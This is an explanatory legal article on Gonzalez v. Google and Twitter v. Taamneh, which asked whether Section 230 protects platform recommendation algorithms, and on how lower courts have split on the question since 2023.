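# Gonzalez v. Google: does Section 230 protect YouTube's recommendation algorithm?

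## The lawsuit, the statute and how the Supreme Court disposed of the case

The United States Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* on May 18, 2023. The family of an American student killed by Islamic State (ISIS) gunmen in Paris in 2015 had sued Google, which owns YouTube. They argued that Google had helped ISIS by letting it post videos, recommending those videos to users, and paying it a share of the advertising money. Google answered that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protected it because other people had made the videos.

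Section 230 most plainly covers hosting what other people post. Whether it also covers recommending those posts is less clear. A recommendation algorithm is software that selects and orders items for a user, often based on that user's past behaviour. One can see its output as an ordinary part of showing other people's posts, or as the platform's own conduct. Two federal appeals courts had concluded that Section 230 covers recommendations. The Supreme Court agreed to consider the question but left it unanswered. It held in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that platforms facing much the same accusations had not aided terrorism, and it sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court.

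### The attack and the complaint

Nohemi Gonzalez was 23 and studying in Paris in the autumn of 2015. According to the federal appeals court decision in *Gonzalez v. Google* (Christen, Berzon and Gould, 2021), she was eating with friends at a café on the evening of November 13 when Abdelhamid Abaaoud, Brahim Abdeslam and Chakib Akrouh, all members of ISIS, fired into the crowd of diners and killed her. Other ISIS attackers struck elsewhere in the city that day, most notoriously at the Bataclan theatre. ISIS claimed responsibility the next day in a written statement and a YouTube video.

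Her father, Reynaldo Gonzalez, sued Google, Twitter and Facebook in June 2016. Other relatives later joined him, and they dropped every defendant except Google. They relied on the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets US nationals recover triple damages for injuries from acts of international terrorism. The statute originally covered only people who commit such acts themselves. In 2016 Congress passed the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (JASTA), which extended liability to those who aid and abet them.

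The family's main complaint was that Google gave ISIS a platform. They alleged that ISIS used YouTube to recruit, threaten and spread fear, and that Google knew it. Google had received complaints and suspended some accounts, but the family said it reviewed videos only when someone reported them, left some ISIS accounts running after deleting part of their content, and did little to stop banned users from returning under new names. They also alleged that YouTube's software, which matched videos to users by their viewing history, led people who had watched one ISIS video to others and helped sympathisers find each other. Finally, Google placed advertisements on videos and shared the revenue with the people who posted them. The family alleged that it had reviewed and approved ISIS videos for this scheme, and so had paid ISIS.

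According to the judges' summary of the complaint, two of the twelve attackers had posted links to ISIS videos on social media, and Abaaoud had appeared in one in March 2014, urging others to join. The summary mentions no allegation that YouTube had recommended a video to any of the attackers, or that any of them had turned to violence after watching one. The plaintiffs' theory was more general. They alleged that YouTube had helped ISIS to grow, and that ISIS had killed Nohemi Gonzalez. No court tested whether the allegations were true, because Google moved to dismiss at the outset. On such a motion, judges assume that the facts in the complaint are true and decide only whether the law would then give the plaintiffs a claim.

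### What Section 230 provides

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York decision, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. Prodigy ran online message boards and deleted some messages because they were offensive or in bad taste. The court reasoned that this made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, and therefore liable for a defamatory message it had not deleted. A service that never looked at its boards would have been safer. Congress wanted services to be able to remove some of what users posted without becoming liable for everything they left up, and to keep the threat of lawsuits from suppressing speech online.

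Under Section 230(c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service", the statute's term for websites, platforms and access providers, "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker of any information" that comes from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing online information. A service can be both. For example, a newspaper's website is an interactive computer service, but it is also the information content provider of its own articles, so Section 230(c)(1) does not protect it for those articles.

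Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and most of the American west, apply the sentence through a three-part test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). Section 230 bars a claim if the defendant is a provider or user of an interactive computer service, if the plaintiff seeks to treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and if the information at issue came from someone else. The Ninth Circuit still uses this test after the Gonzalez litigation, and set out the same three parts in April 2026 in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a suit over attacks and misinformation in Myanmar.

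For a claim about recommendations, the last part of the *Barnes* test is usually the hardest to apply, because a platform always does something to the material it displays and a court must decide when that makes it a co-author. The Ninth Circuit uses the material contribution test, under which a service loses protection when it contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Making the content easier to find or more prominent is not enough.

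Two of that court's precedents show when a site loses Section 230 protection. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), a prankster posted a libellous profile of an actress on a dating site, and the site's matching feature spread it to more people. The site kept its protection because it had done nothing to encourage the libel. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a site for finding flatmates required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose from ready-made answers what they wanted in a flatmate on the same points. The plaintiffs alleged that this violated housing discrimination law. The site lost protection for the options that made the listings unlawful, because it had written them itself. It kept protection for an "Additional Comments" box, where users could write what they liked.

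### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The district court dismissed the Gonzalez suit, mostly under Section 230, and the family appealed. In June 2021 the Ninth Circuit decided the appeal together with two others, *Taamneh*, about a massacre in Istanbul, and *Clayborn*, about the December 2015 shooting at an office party in San Bernardino, California. *Clayborn* failed because the families had not plausibly alleged that ISIS committed, planned or authorised the attack, which it praised only afterwards.

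The Gonzalez family first argued that Section 230 did not apply to their case because it did not reach killings abroad, because JASTA had implicitly repealed it for terrorism claims, and because its exception for federal criminal law covered their suit, since supporting terrorists is a crime. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Section 230 regulates the imposition of liability, which happens in an American courtroom, that nothing in JASTA's text conflicts with Section 230, and that the exception covers criminal prosecutions, not suits for damages like this one.

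The family next argued that they were not treating Google as a publisher. They said they were holding it to a duty not to support terrorists, the same duty that would forbid Wal-Mart to supply ISIS with fertiliser or knives. Judge Morgan Christen, writing for herself and Judge Marsha Berzon, rejected the comparison because Google's alleged support consisted of publication, so a duty to withhold that support was a duty not to publish.

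The majority followed *Carafano* and the more recent *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) on recommendations. In *Dyroff*, a man had died from laced heroin he bought from someone he met on a message board that used algorithms to suggest groups to its users. *Dyroff* had treated recommendations as tools for passing on what others say, with no content of their own. The majority saw no material difference on YouTube. The family had not alleged that Google singled out ISIS videos for promotion or had built its site to attract them. The algorithm handled them like any other videos, serving them to people whose history suggested that they would watch. The majority granted that this was more sophisticated than a search engine, where the user types in a query, but thought the principle was the same, since the user's own behaviour determines the results in both cases. The Second Circuit had also ruled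 for Facebook in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a similar suit over attacks by Hamas.

The majority held only that content-neutral algorithms do not expose a site to liability "without more", and said it had not ruled out that an algorithm could create content. It said its precedents required this result, and it shared some of the unease about how broadly Section 230 had come to apply. Berzon joined the opinion in full but wrote separately to urge the court to reconsider those precedents. Judge Ronald Gould dissented from the holding on algorithms.

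The court held, however, that Section 230 did not cover the claims about advertising money, because paying someone is not publishing them and Google could have stopped the alleged payments without changing any videos on YouTube. It still dismissed these claims because the family had not met the requirements of the Anti-Terrorism Act itself. Direct liability required an act that appeared to be intended to intimidate a population or coerce a government, and the complaint described a company trying to make money. Aiding and abetting required substantial help, and the family had said nothing about how much money ISIS received. The district court had offered them a chance to amend these claims, and they had declined it.

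In *Taamneh*, the district court had not reached Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit declined to consider it first. It asked only whether the family had a claim for aiding and abetting, and concluded that they did. The same panel therefore revived the family's claims on the same day it ended the Gonzalez family's very similar claims about hosting and recommending ISIS videos.

### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

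The Gonzalez family asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling on Section 230, and Twitter asked it to review the ruling on aiding and abetting in *Taamneh*. The Court took *Taamneh* on October 3, 2022, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report* (2022), and took *Gonzalez* the same month. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Antitrust and Section 230*, this was the first term in which the justices had seemed open to interpreting the statute. Taking both cases also gave them a way to avoid interpreting it, because Section 230 is a defence, and a defendant needs one only if the plaintiff has a claim.

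*Taamneh* arose from an attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul shortly after midnight on January 1, 2017. Abdulkadir Masharipov, whom ISIS had trained, fired more than 120 rounds in seven minutes, killing 39 people and injuring 69. The relatives of one victim, a Jordanian named Nawras Alassaf, are US nationals. They sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under JASTA, which makes liable anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance," a person who commits an act of international terrorism. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explained that JASTA's preamble names *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., as the guide to interpreting those words.

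In *Halberstam*, Bernard Welch killed Michael Halberstam, a physician, during a burglary. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there, but for years she had kept his accounts, written letters of sale for the stolen goods and falsified tax returns to hide the income. The court held her liable for the death. Under its rule, a helper is liable if the person receiving help commits a wrong that causes an injury, the helper is generally aware of playing a part in something unlawful, and the helper knowingly and substantially assists the wrong. The court listed six considerations for judging whether help is substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relation to the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind, and how long the help went on.

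*Halberstam* involved a burglar's bookkeeper and was an awkward model for a company with more than a billion users, so the Supreme Court treated it as a summary of older common-law principles, which judges should apply flexibly. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion for a unanimous Court requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", according to the law firm Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023). A critic in Lawfare objected that Congress had chosen *Halberstam* and that the Court had in effect rewritten the statute by mixing in other factors from the common law.

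The Supreme Court also held that a defendant must have aided the particular act that injured the plaintiff. When the Ninth Circuit analysed the payments to ISIS in *Gonzalez*, it had taken the relevant wrong to be the group's whole campaign of terrorism, of which the Paris attacks were a foreseeable result. On that view, general help to ISIS could be enough. The Supreme Court added that the link between the defendant's help and the act need not always be strict. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *SCOTUS Rejects Claims That Twitter, Google and Others Aided and Abetted* that the Court did not define how close the link must be.

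Under those rules, the claim failed. *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*, by Amy Howe, who reports on the Court, summarizes the Court's reasoning. Creating a platform is not culpable merely because bad people can use it, and the same is true of mobile phones and email. The companies had dealt with ISIS at "arm's length", as they did with everyone else. The family had never alleged that ISIS used the platforms to plan the Reina attack. Without a concrete link to that attack, their theory would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere in the world.

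The family's best answer was that recommending is something a company actively does. Thomas disagreed, writing that the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", matching any video with any user likely to watch it and treating ISIS videos as they would cookery videos. Once the algorithms were running, the companies had at most "stood back and watched". That left only their failure to remove ISIS, and the common law seldom holds people liable for failing to act.

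The Ninth Circuit made a similar argument in *Gonzalez*, but used it to decide whether Section 230 applied. It reasoned that Google, by treating all videos equally, had not helped to create the unlawful content and was therefore protected. The Supreme Court concluded from equal treatment that the companies had not joined in the crime. *Taamneh* therefore does not settle whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech or someone else's.

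The opinion gives some idea of what might have changed the result. Thomas wrote that the claim would have been stronger if the family had identified an independent legal duty to remove ISIS content. The Court required a "strong showing" for help this remote, and evidence that the companies knew of the attack, or of a traceable connection between their services and the attackers, would have helped to provide one. Evidence that a company had favoured ISIS's videos over others would presumably have helped too, because its algorithms would then no longer have been "agnostic". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion but wrote a short concurrence calling it "narrow in important respects" and warning that other allegations, on other records, might lead to different results.

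The word "passive" has drawn the sharpest criticism. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* argued that the Court treated building a platform as a single act, finished at launch, even though a company continuously runs, maintains and updates its software, and the service would eventually stop if it didn't. The essay cited a California case about life support, in which the court compared each pulse of a respirator to an injection given by hand. By the same reasoning, the essay argued, each recommendation is an act of the company that runs the algorithm, and automating it should not make it an omission.

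Thomas's opinion contains a reply of sorts, which is that if running a general service counted as active help, any communications provider would be liable for any wrong it knew its customers were committing. The essay answered that the requirements of knowledge and a link to the crime already prevent this. That seems right, but it also limits the criticism's practical effect. The essay conceded that *Taamneh* would probably have come out the same way had the Court called the companies' help active, because they apparently did not know of the Reina attack and their services had too little to do with it. Whether help is called active or passive matters more for a future plaintiff who can prove knowledge and a close link, but who may still have to show that the platform had a duty to act.

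*Taamneh* has since been used outside terrorism cases. In March 2026 the Court held unanimously that Cox, an internet provider, was not liable for its customers' music piracy (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Thomas again wrote that knowing a service will be used unlawfully is not enough to make its provider liable, a passage Mayer Brown (2026) highlighted. The clearest use of *Taamneh* was in Justice Sonia Sotomayor's concurrence, which Jackson joined. She drew on it to argue that aiding-and-abetting principles should remain a route to copyright liability, though Cox's conduct did not meet them (Knobbe Martens, *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*).

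### The three-page opinion in *Gonzalez*

The Court issued its three-page, unsigned (*per curiam*) opinion in *Gonzalez* on the same day as *Taamneh*. The family's lawyers had conceded that their allegations were materially the same as those in *Taamneh*, according to the law firm Covington's *The US Supreme Court Punts on Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), so the claims about hosting and recommending appeared to fail as that case had. The claims about advertising money had already failed in the Ninth Circuit, and the family had not asked the Supreme Court to review that part of the ruling. Since little or nothing of the complaint seemed likely to survive, the justices saw no need to decide what Section 230 means.

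The Supreme Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and told that court to reconsider the case in light of *Taamneh*. Howe read the order as a sign that the suit was unlikely to survive, and the family seems to have had little left to argue under the existing complaint.

The opinion sets almost no precedent on Section 230. The Supreme Court neither approved nor rejected the Ninth Circuit's reading, and it vacated the judgment, so the 2021 ruling no longer binds anyone. But that ruling had mostly applied older decisions, which the Supreme Court left in place. *Carafano*, *Roommates.com* and *Dyroff* remained law in the Ninth Circuit, and *Force* in the Second. A platform sued over its recommendations could still cite all of them, though a plaintiff could correctly reply that the Supreme Court had never endorsed any of them.

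## The competing readings of Section 230 put to the Supreme Court

The US government took part in *Gonzalez* as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider who advises the court. The Department of Justice framed the question in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Vacatur* as whether Section 230(c)(1) bars claims that Google violated the Anti-Terrorism Act by hosting ISIS videos and "providing targeted recommendations" for them. By the time of the argument, on February 21, 2023, only the recommendations were in dispute. Justice Sotomayor pointed out that most of the complaint was about Google's failure to take ISIS off YouTube, and the family's lawyer, Eric Schnapper, replied that they were not pressing that claim (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He said the statute would protect YouTube if it stopped recommending videos and left "all sorts of horrible stuff" on its site.

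Much of the case concerned whether the law could treat unrequested recommendations differently from search results. Suppose a viewer finishes an ISIS video, and YouTube lists another under "Up next" and plays it if the viewer does nothing. ISIS made the second video, but YouTube's software chose it without a request from the viewer. Now suppose someone types a man's name into a search engine, and the first result is a page falsely calling him a shoplifter. Here too, a third party supplied the content and software put it first, but the user had entered a query.

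### Google: ordering is part of publishing

Lisa Blatt, arguing for Google, defined publishing as communicating information and said that nobody can do it without organising the material. She argued that publishing anything implies that the reader might like to see it, and that an "Up next" list conveys only that message. If plaintiffs could sue over the message alone, she said, they could always get around Section 230, because a site that shows other people's videos has to show some before others.

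Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, argued that Section 230 bars a claim, whatever the plaintiff calls it, if the harm comes from information that someone else provided. The family's theory was that ISIS videos had radicalised people. On Blatt's reading, the harm therefore came from the videos, and Section 230 protected YouTube for listing another one, just as it protected search engines. But it would not protect a dating site that refused to match Black users with white ones, because that harm does not depend on what anyone's profile says.

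Blatt also denied that search engines merely answer requests. Two people who type "football" get different results depending on their search history and location, since the word means soccer in most of the world. A rule against tailoring results to the user would therefore also cover search, and she saw no workable way to decide how much tailoring was too much.

Google's best textual argument came from the statute's definitions. An "interactive computer service" includes an "access software provider", which supplies tools that, among other things, "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or organise it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the family's reading would make the statute defeat itself, since a website would lose protection for the same sorting that qualified it. Schnapper answered that the list describes only software providers, such as the companies that mailed out diskettes in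 1996 to get people online, and not services like YouTube. Malcolm Stewart, for the government, gave the better answer that the definition identifies who gets protection, but the protection is only against liability for other people's content.

Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, urged the Court to uphold the existing precedents. They wanted legal responsibility for a post or video to rest with the person who creates it, according to *Sen. Wyden and former Rep. Cox Urge Supreme Court To Uphold Precedent* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2023). They also said they had drafted the law in a "technology-neutral manner" to cover future ways of distributing content, according to Gizmodo's *The Bipartisan Representatives Who Originally Wrote the Law Champion 230*. Their account weakens the argument that Congress protected only the services it knew in 1996.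 It helps less on the main question, because the family agreed that creators should answer for what they create but thought YouTube had created something itself.

Google had support from creators as well as large platforms. *Summaries of Amicus Briefs in support of Google in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), from the technology trade group NetChoice, includes a joint brief by Authors Alliance and a group of internet creators. Creators have a stake in recommendations, which can bring them an audience they could not afford to reach through advertising. Blatt said that Google would probably survive broader liability, but that smaller sites might not. She gave the example of Yelp, a review site that had faced what she called "almost crushing litigation" from people who accused it of bias.

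### The family: YouTube's own act and message

Schnapper asked the Court to decide whether YouTube's conduct fit each phrase of Section 230(c)(1), rather than adopt a special rule for recommendations.

Schnapper interpreted the phrase "treated as the publisher" by distinguishing between a video and encouragement to watch it. His example was an email in *Dyroff*, the case about laced heroin. The website had sent a user links and a message that there was something new under the question of where to buy heroin in Jacksonville, Florida. Other people had written the posts, but the website had written the email. Schnapper argued that Section 230 did not protect the email, and that YouTube did much the same thing when it encouraged a viewer to watch an ISIS video.

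Schnapper also argued that some of what YouTube displayed was not "provided by another". He called the site's clickable video thumbnails joint creations because the picture comes from the uploader and the embedded web address from YouTube. He compared them to a catalogue that a bookseller writes and hands to a customer. This was probably the family's weakest argument. When Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked what would happen if YouTube used a plain screenshot instead, he conceded that this would be entirely third-party content. His argument therefore made protection depend on a technical detail unrelated to terrorism. The government also rejected it, reasoning that a web address only gives the location of content. Blatt added that the complaint never mentioned thumbnails.

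Schnapper relied mainly on the words "interactive computer service" in his argument about "Up next". He argued that YouTube acts as one when it delivers what a user has requested, but not when it keeps sending videos the user did not request. The government replied that a person who opens YouTube has already gained access to its server, and that the definition requires nothing more. It noted that the family had not disputed this point in the lower courts.

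Under the family's reading, the search engine would not be liable for the page about the shoplifter, or for displaying a line from it. But when Justice Elena Kagan asked whether it could be liable for how it ranked its results, Schnapper said yes. He cited the European Union's fine of about 2 billion euros against Google for using its rankings against competitors. Kagan seemed troubled that the theory extended to ordinary search. Schnapper tried to reassure her that few laws penalise a recommendation. He said that telling someone to read a book that turns out to be libellous is not itself libel, and that the terrorism statute was unusual in possibly covering encouragement to watch a video.

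Some appeals judges had already made a simpler case for this result, as the Department of Justice recounted. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part when the Second Circuit ruled for Facebook in *Force v. Facebook* in 2019. He thought that when a platform makes a personalised suggestion, it tells the user that it "thinks you", specifically, will like something. He considered that message the platform's own, and holding the platform liable for it different from holding it liable for what others post. He would still have protected Facebook for hosting the posts.

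Judge Gould adopted Katzmann's view when *Gonzalez* reached the Ninth Circuit in 2021. He would have protected YouTube for carrying ISIS's videos but not for recommending them based on what a user had watched. Judge Berzon felt bound by precedent to join the majority, but would otherwise have held that "publisher" does not cover promoting or recommending content. Neither judge's reading depended on Schnapper's theory of thumbnails.

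### The government: a separate claim that may still fail

The government agreed with Google that YouTube had not helped to create the ISIS videos, because ISIS had finished and uploaded them before any algorithm recommended them. But it thought the Ninth Circuit majority had ended its analysis too soon, because a platform that isn't responsible for someone else's video can still be liable for its own conduct.

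Stewart explained this with Google's own analogy of a bookseller, which Chief Justice John Roberts had put to Schnapper. A customer asks for a book about the baseball player Roger Maris, and the bookseller points to a table of sports books. Stewart supposed that state law protected booksellers from all liability for the contents of their books. He said that law would not apply to a suit over the pointing, because the pointing was the bookseller's own statement about the book rather than part of its contents. The suit would fail anyway, since pointing at a table is not unlawful. The bookseller would still be protected from liability for everything in the book.

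Under the government's test, Section 230 bars a claim if the defendant could avoid liability only by removing or refusing someone else's content. YouTube could have left the second ISIS video on its site but kept it out of "Up next", so a claim about the placement could proceed. A court would then have to ignore YouTube's hosting and judge the recommendation as if the video were on another company's website. The family would still have to prove its claim under the Anti-Terrorism Act. The government doubted that they could, and argued in *Taamneh* that similar allegations fell short.

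The government took the same approach to search. Justice Barrett asked about a search engine that ranked ISIS's own videos above articles about ISIS, and Stewart said this would be the same as *Gonzalez*. He argued that Section 230 did not protect the order of results because the search engine chose it, but that few laws dictate what the order must be.

To explain why the government wanted to preserve these claims even if so few could succeed, Stewart described a job site that sends well-paid openings mostly to white applicants and worse ones to equally qualified Black applicants. Employers wrote all the listings, but the site decided who saw them. Blatt agreed that Section 230 would not protect such a site, so the example distinguished the two sides' positions less clearly than Stewart had hoped. The difference is clearer for a platform that deliberately put ISIS videos at the top of people's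 queues to win support for ISIS. Under Google's test, the harm would still come from the videos, while the government's test might allow a plaintiff to win by linking the promotion to an attack.

### The argument about distributors

A narrower reading would have exposed YouTube to liability even for hosting videos. At common law, a newspaper could be liable for printing a libel unknowingly, while a distributor such as a bookshop was liable only if it knew or should have known about the libel. The court in *Stratton Oakmont* had treated Prodigy like a newspaper. In 2020, when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma*, Justice Thomas suggested that Congress might have meant only to undo that ruling. On his reading, as the Department of Justice summarised it, Section 230(c)(1) prevents strict liability for other people's posts but leaves a platform open to claims that it knew,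 or should have known, what it was distributing.

This reading makes the difference between hosting and recommending much less important. YouTube could be liable for an ISIS video that it knew about and left up, whether or not the video appeared in "Up next". A search engine could also be liable if it learned that the page about the shoplifter was false and kept listing it.

Thomas also thought it would be odd for Congress to abolish distributor liability in the same law that elsewhere imposed it for knowingly displaying indecent material to minors. The government answered that private plaintiffs may never have been able to sue under that provision. It objected mainly to his reading of "publisher". Defamation law treats everyone who helps spread a statement as a publisher, and leading treatises call libraries and newsstands "secondary publishers". A bookshop is liable for publishing a defamatory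 statement, though only if it has a guilty state of mind.

Justice Samuel Alito asked Stewart whether, under the government's reading, Section 230 would protect YouTube if a restaurant's competitor posted a fake video of rats in the restaurant's kitchen and YouTube refused to remove it despite knowing it was false. Stewart said it would. Alito doubted that Congress had meant the protection to go that far.

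Justice Jackson also preferred a narrow reading. She noted that the protections appear under a heading about "good samaritan" blocking and screening, and thought Congress had wanted only to stop platforms from being punished for trying to clean up their sites. Blatt replied that if knowledge were enough for liability, sites would have a reason to stop looking for bad material, because they could be liable for whatever they found and left up. She also argued that Section 230's exception for federal criminal law would have little purpose if the section blocked only strict liability, because very few federal crimes are strict-liability offences. Her first argument is stronger because it implies that Jackson's reading would discourage the cleanup Jackson thought Congress wanted to protect. However, the question was not before the Court, as Stewart confirmed when Kavanaugh asked.

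### How the positions held up at the argument

Thomas had earlier expressed doubts about Section 230, but he began by pressing the family's lawyer, Schnapper. In the official transcript of *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2023), he asked whether YouTube used the same algorithm to show cooking videos to people interested in cooking and ISIS videos to people interested in ISIS. Schnapper said it did, but that nothing in Section 230 made neutrality a defence. Thomas said he did not see how a standard feature became aiding and abetting when the subject was ISIS. Schnapper answered that officials and the media had repeatedly warned the companies. Thomas replied that the complaint had now shifted from recommending videos to failing to act.

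Kagan asked Blatt about the opposite case, in which someone designed an algorithm to push ISIS videos at people who had shown no interest in them. Blatt said that Section 230 would still protect the platform unless it had colluded with ISIS, which would fall under the exception for criminal law. That exception would have been of little help to the Gonzalez family, because the Ninth Circuit had held that it covers prosecutions and not private suits. Kagan then asked about an algorithm that picked out defamatory posts and showed them to millions of people who would never have seen them. Blatt again said that Section 230 would protect the platform, which was the least attractive consequence of her position.

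Blatt had more trouble with words that a site adds itself. She accepted that an endorsement could fall outside Section 230, but said that headings such as "Trending now" should be protected. When Jackson asked about an ISIS video in a "featured" box on YouTube's home page, Blatt said that the home page was protected but the word "featured" might not be. This is a weakness in Google's reading, because if an explicit "we think you'll like this" can be the platform's own speech, it is hard to explain why conveying the same thought through a video's position cannot be. Roberts made a related point when he told Blatt that YouTube, not the video's maker, had supplied the recommendation.

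Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted the Ninth Circuit's reliance on "neutral tools". He said that the phrase is not in the statute, that software can generate its own content, and that he was not sure any algorithm was neutral, since most are designed to maximise profit. He suggested sending the case back so that the lower court could consider whether YouTube had done more than pick, choose, analyse or digest content. Blatt replied that neutrality had never been the Ninth Circuit's test. She said the judges had mentioned it because the complaint alleged nothing wrong with the algorithm.

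Barrett raised a problem for both of Google's opponents. Section 230 protects users as well as providers, so she asked whether someone who retweeted an ISIS video would lose protection. Schnapper said the retweet would be new content, and tried to avoid the consequence by reading "user" to mean something like a copy shop that lets customers check email on its computers. Barrett did not seem persuaded. Stewart said the retweeter could not be treated as the video's original author, but he was unsure whether the retweet itself could lead to liability. He pointed out that a person decides to share each post, while a platform makes its choices in bulk. That distinction seems, if anything, to make the individual look more responsible.

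Several justices worried more about the lawsuits that could follow than about this one. Kagan told Stewart that every display of content involves a choice about how to present it, so his rule would create "a world of lawsuits". Roberts expected far more suits over defamation, discrimination and antitrust than over terrorism. Stewart replied that many of the amici had misunderstood the government's position. He said Section 230 would still bar liability for the underlying content, and judges could dismiss most of the remaining claims early. Blatt objected that a site would still have to defend its design under the negligence law of fifty states, and that even an alphabetical list could bring a complaint from a business whose name began with Z.

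Nobody could say how many such suits there would be, which made some justices wonder whether the Court should act at all. Kagan called Section 230 a "pre-algorithm statute" that judges had to apply to a "post-algorithm world". Schnapper replied that the statute would have meant the same thing if clerks at Prodigy had matched users with posts from a box of file cards. Blatt disputed the history, citing a brief by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) and six technologists that traced targeted recommendations to online newsgroups between 1992 and 1994. If she was right, such tools already existed when Congress passed the law, though that does not prove Congress meant to protect them.

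Kagan could see no obvious reason why technology companies should escape costs that other industries bear, but she thought Congress might be the one to change this. She said the justices were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet". Kavanaugh agreed that the burden of changing the law should fall on Congress, especially since the appeals courts had long read the statute Google's way. Schnapper answered that only three decisions had dealt with recommendations. He argued that if a new practice did not fit the words of the 1996 law, it was up to the industry to ask Congress to amend it.

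### Where the readings part

Google and the government both read "publisher" broadly to cover anyone who communicates information, but they disagreed about when a lawsuit *treats* a platform as one. Google argued that a lawsuit does so whenever the harm comes from someone else's content, while the government argued that it does so only when the platform could avoid liability by removing or refusing that content. Berzon would have narrowed "publisher" to exclude promotion, and Thomas had suggested that the word might refer only to strict liability.

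The second disagreement is about whether an "Up next" list contains any information besides the videos. Katzmann and the government thought it also contains a message from the platform to a particular viewer. Google thought every act of publishing carries such a message, so the message could not be a separate basis for liability. Personalisation makes Katzmann's view more intuitive, but the government's argument did not depend on it. Stewart would have said the same of a list identical for everyone, because the platform would still have chosen the order.

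Lawyers on both sides argued that Section 230's protection did not depend on an algorithm's neutrality. The Ninth Circuit majority had relied on YouTube's equal treatment of all videos, but Schnapper and Stewart said this was irrelevant to Section 230, and Blatt told Kagan that even a biased algorithm would be protected. The government thought bias mattered at the next stage, as evidence that a platform had knowingly helped a wrongdoer, while Google held that a private suit over ISIS's videos would never reach that stage.

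## How courts have divided on recommendations since 2023

*Gonzalez* left lower courts to decide suits about recommendations without new guidance from the Supreme Court on Section 230. On July 1, 2024, the Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice*, a First Amendment case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate their users' posts. The case was not about Section 230, but the majority described a curated feed as the platform's own expression, and plaintiffs soon used that description to argue that Section 230 does not protect recommendations.

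### Is a recommendation the platform's own speech?

The Court sent both *Moody* cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, still explained how the First Amendment applies to a feed such as Facebook's. A platform is "making expressive choices" when it uses its own standards to decide which posts to show and in what order, even if software carries out those choices, much as a newspaper does when it selects other people's articles.

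The majority declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online and apply none of the platform's own content standards. Justice Barrett doubted in her concurrence that such an algorithm expresses anything. The majority's exclusion of these feeds matters here because the Court had described the algorithms in *Taamneh* in roughly the same terms a year earlier.

Eight weeks after *Moody*, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, decided *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok's algorithm had recommended "Blackout Challenge" videos to a ten-year-old girl. The videos encouraged viewers to film themselves being choked, and she unintentionally hanged herself while trying the challenge. Her mother sued. The court reasoned that a curated feed is the platform's own expressive activity under *Moody*, while Section 230 protects only information "provided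 by another". TikTok's recommendations were therefore its own speech, and Section 230 did not bar a suit over them. The court noted that the girl had not searched for the videos and suggested that it might have seen TikTok differently if she had, a distinction Schnapper had tried to draw for YouTube.

*Anderson* reached much the same result as Judge Katzmann had in 2019, but it relied on a Supreme Court opinion that may not support it. TikTok's feed did not respond *only* to what users did, because it also used demographic information. But a user's age is not a content standard either, so it is unclear whether the *Moody* reservation covers the feed. The law review essay *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* notes that Justice Alito, joined by Thomas and Gorsuch, regarded Kagan's analysis as dicta, remarks unnecessary to the decision and so not binding. The essay also warns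 of a new "moderator's dilemma", which recalls *Stratton Oakmont*. If choosing among posts is the platform's own speech, a platform can reduce its potential liability by choosing less.

The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta* in February 2025. The plaintiff was the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, the pastor whom Dylann Roof murdered with eight others at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. She argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise Roof by feeding him extremist material. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims about how the algorithm arranged that material. It treated decisions about whether and how to display other people's posts as ordinary editorial work, like a newspaper editor's choice of what to put on the front page.

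The main objection to *Anderson* is that the First Amendment and Section 230 can protect the same act. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter makes an expressive choice and also publishes what someone else wrote. A divided New York appeals court adopted this view in July 2025, in a suit over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. It held that recommending content is publishing, which Section 230 protects, and also an editorial decision, which the First Amendment protects, according to the law firm Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025).

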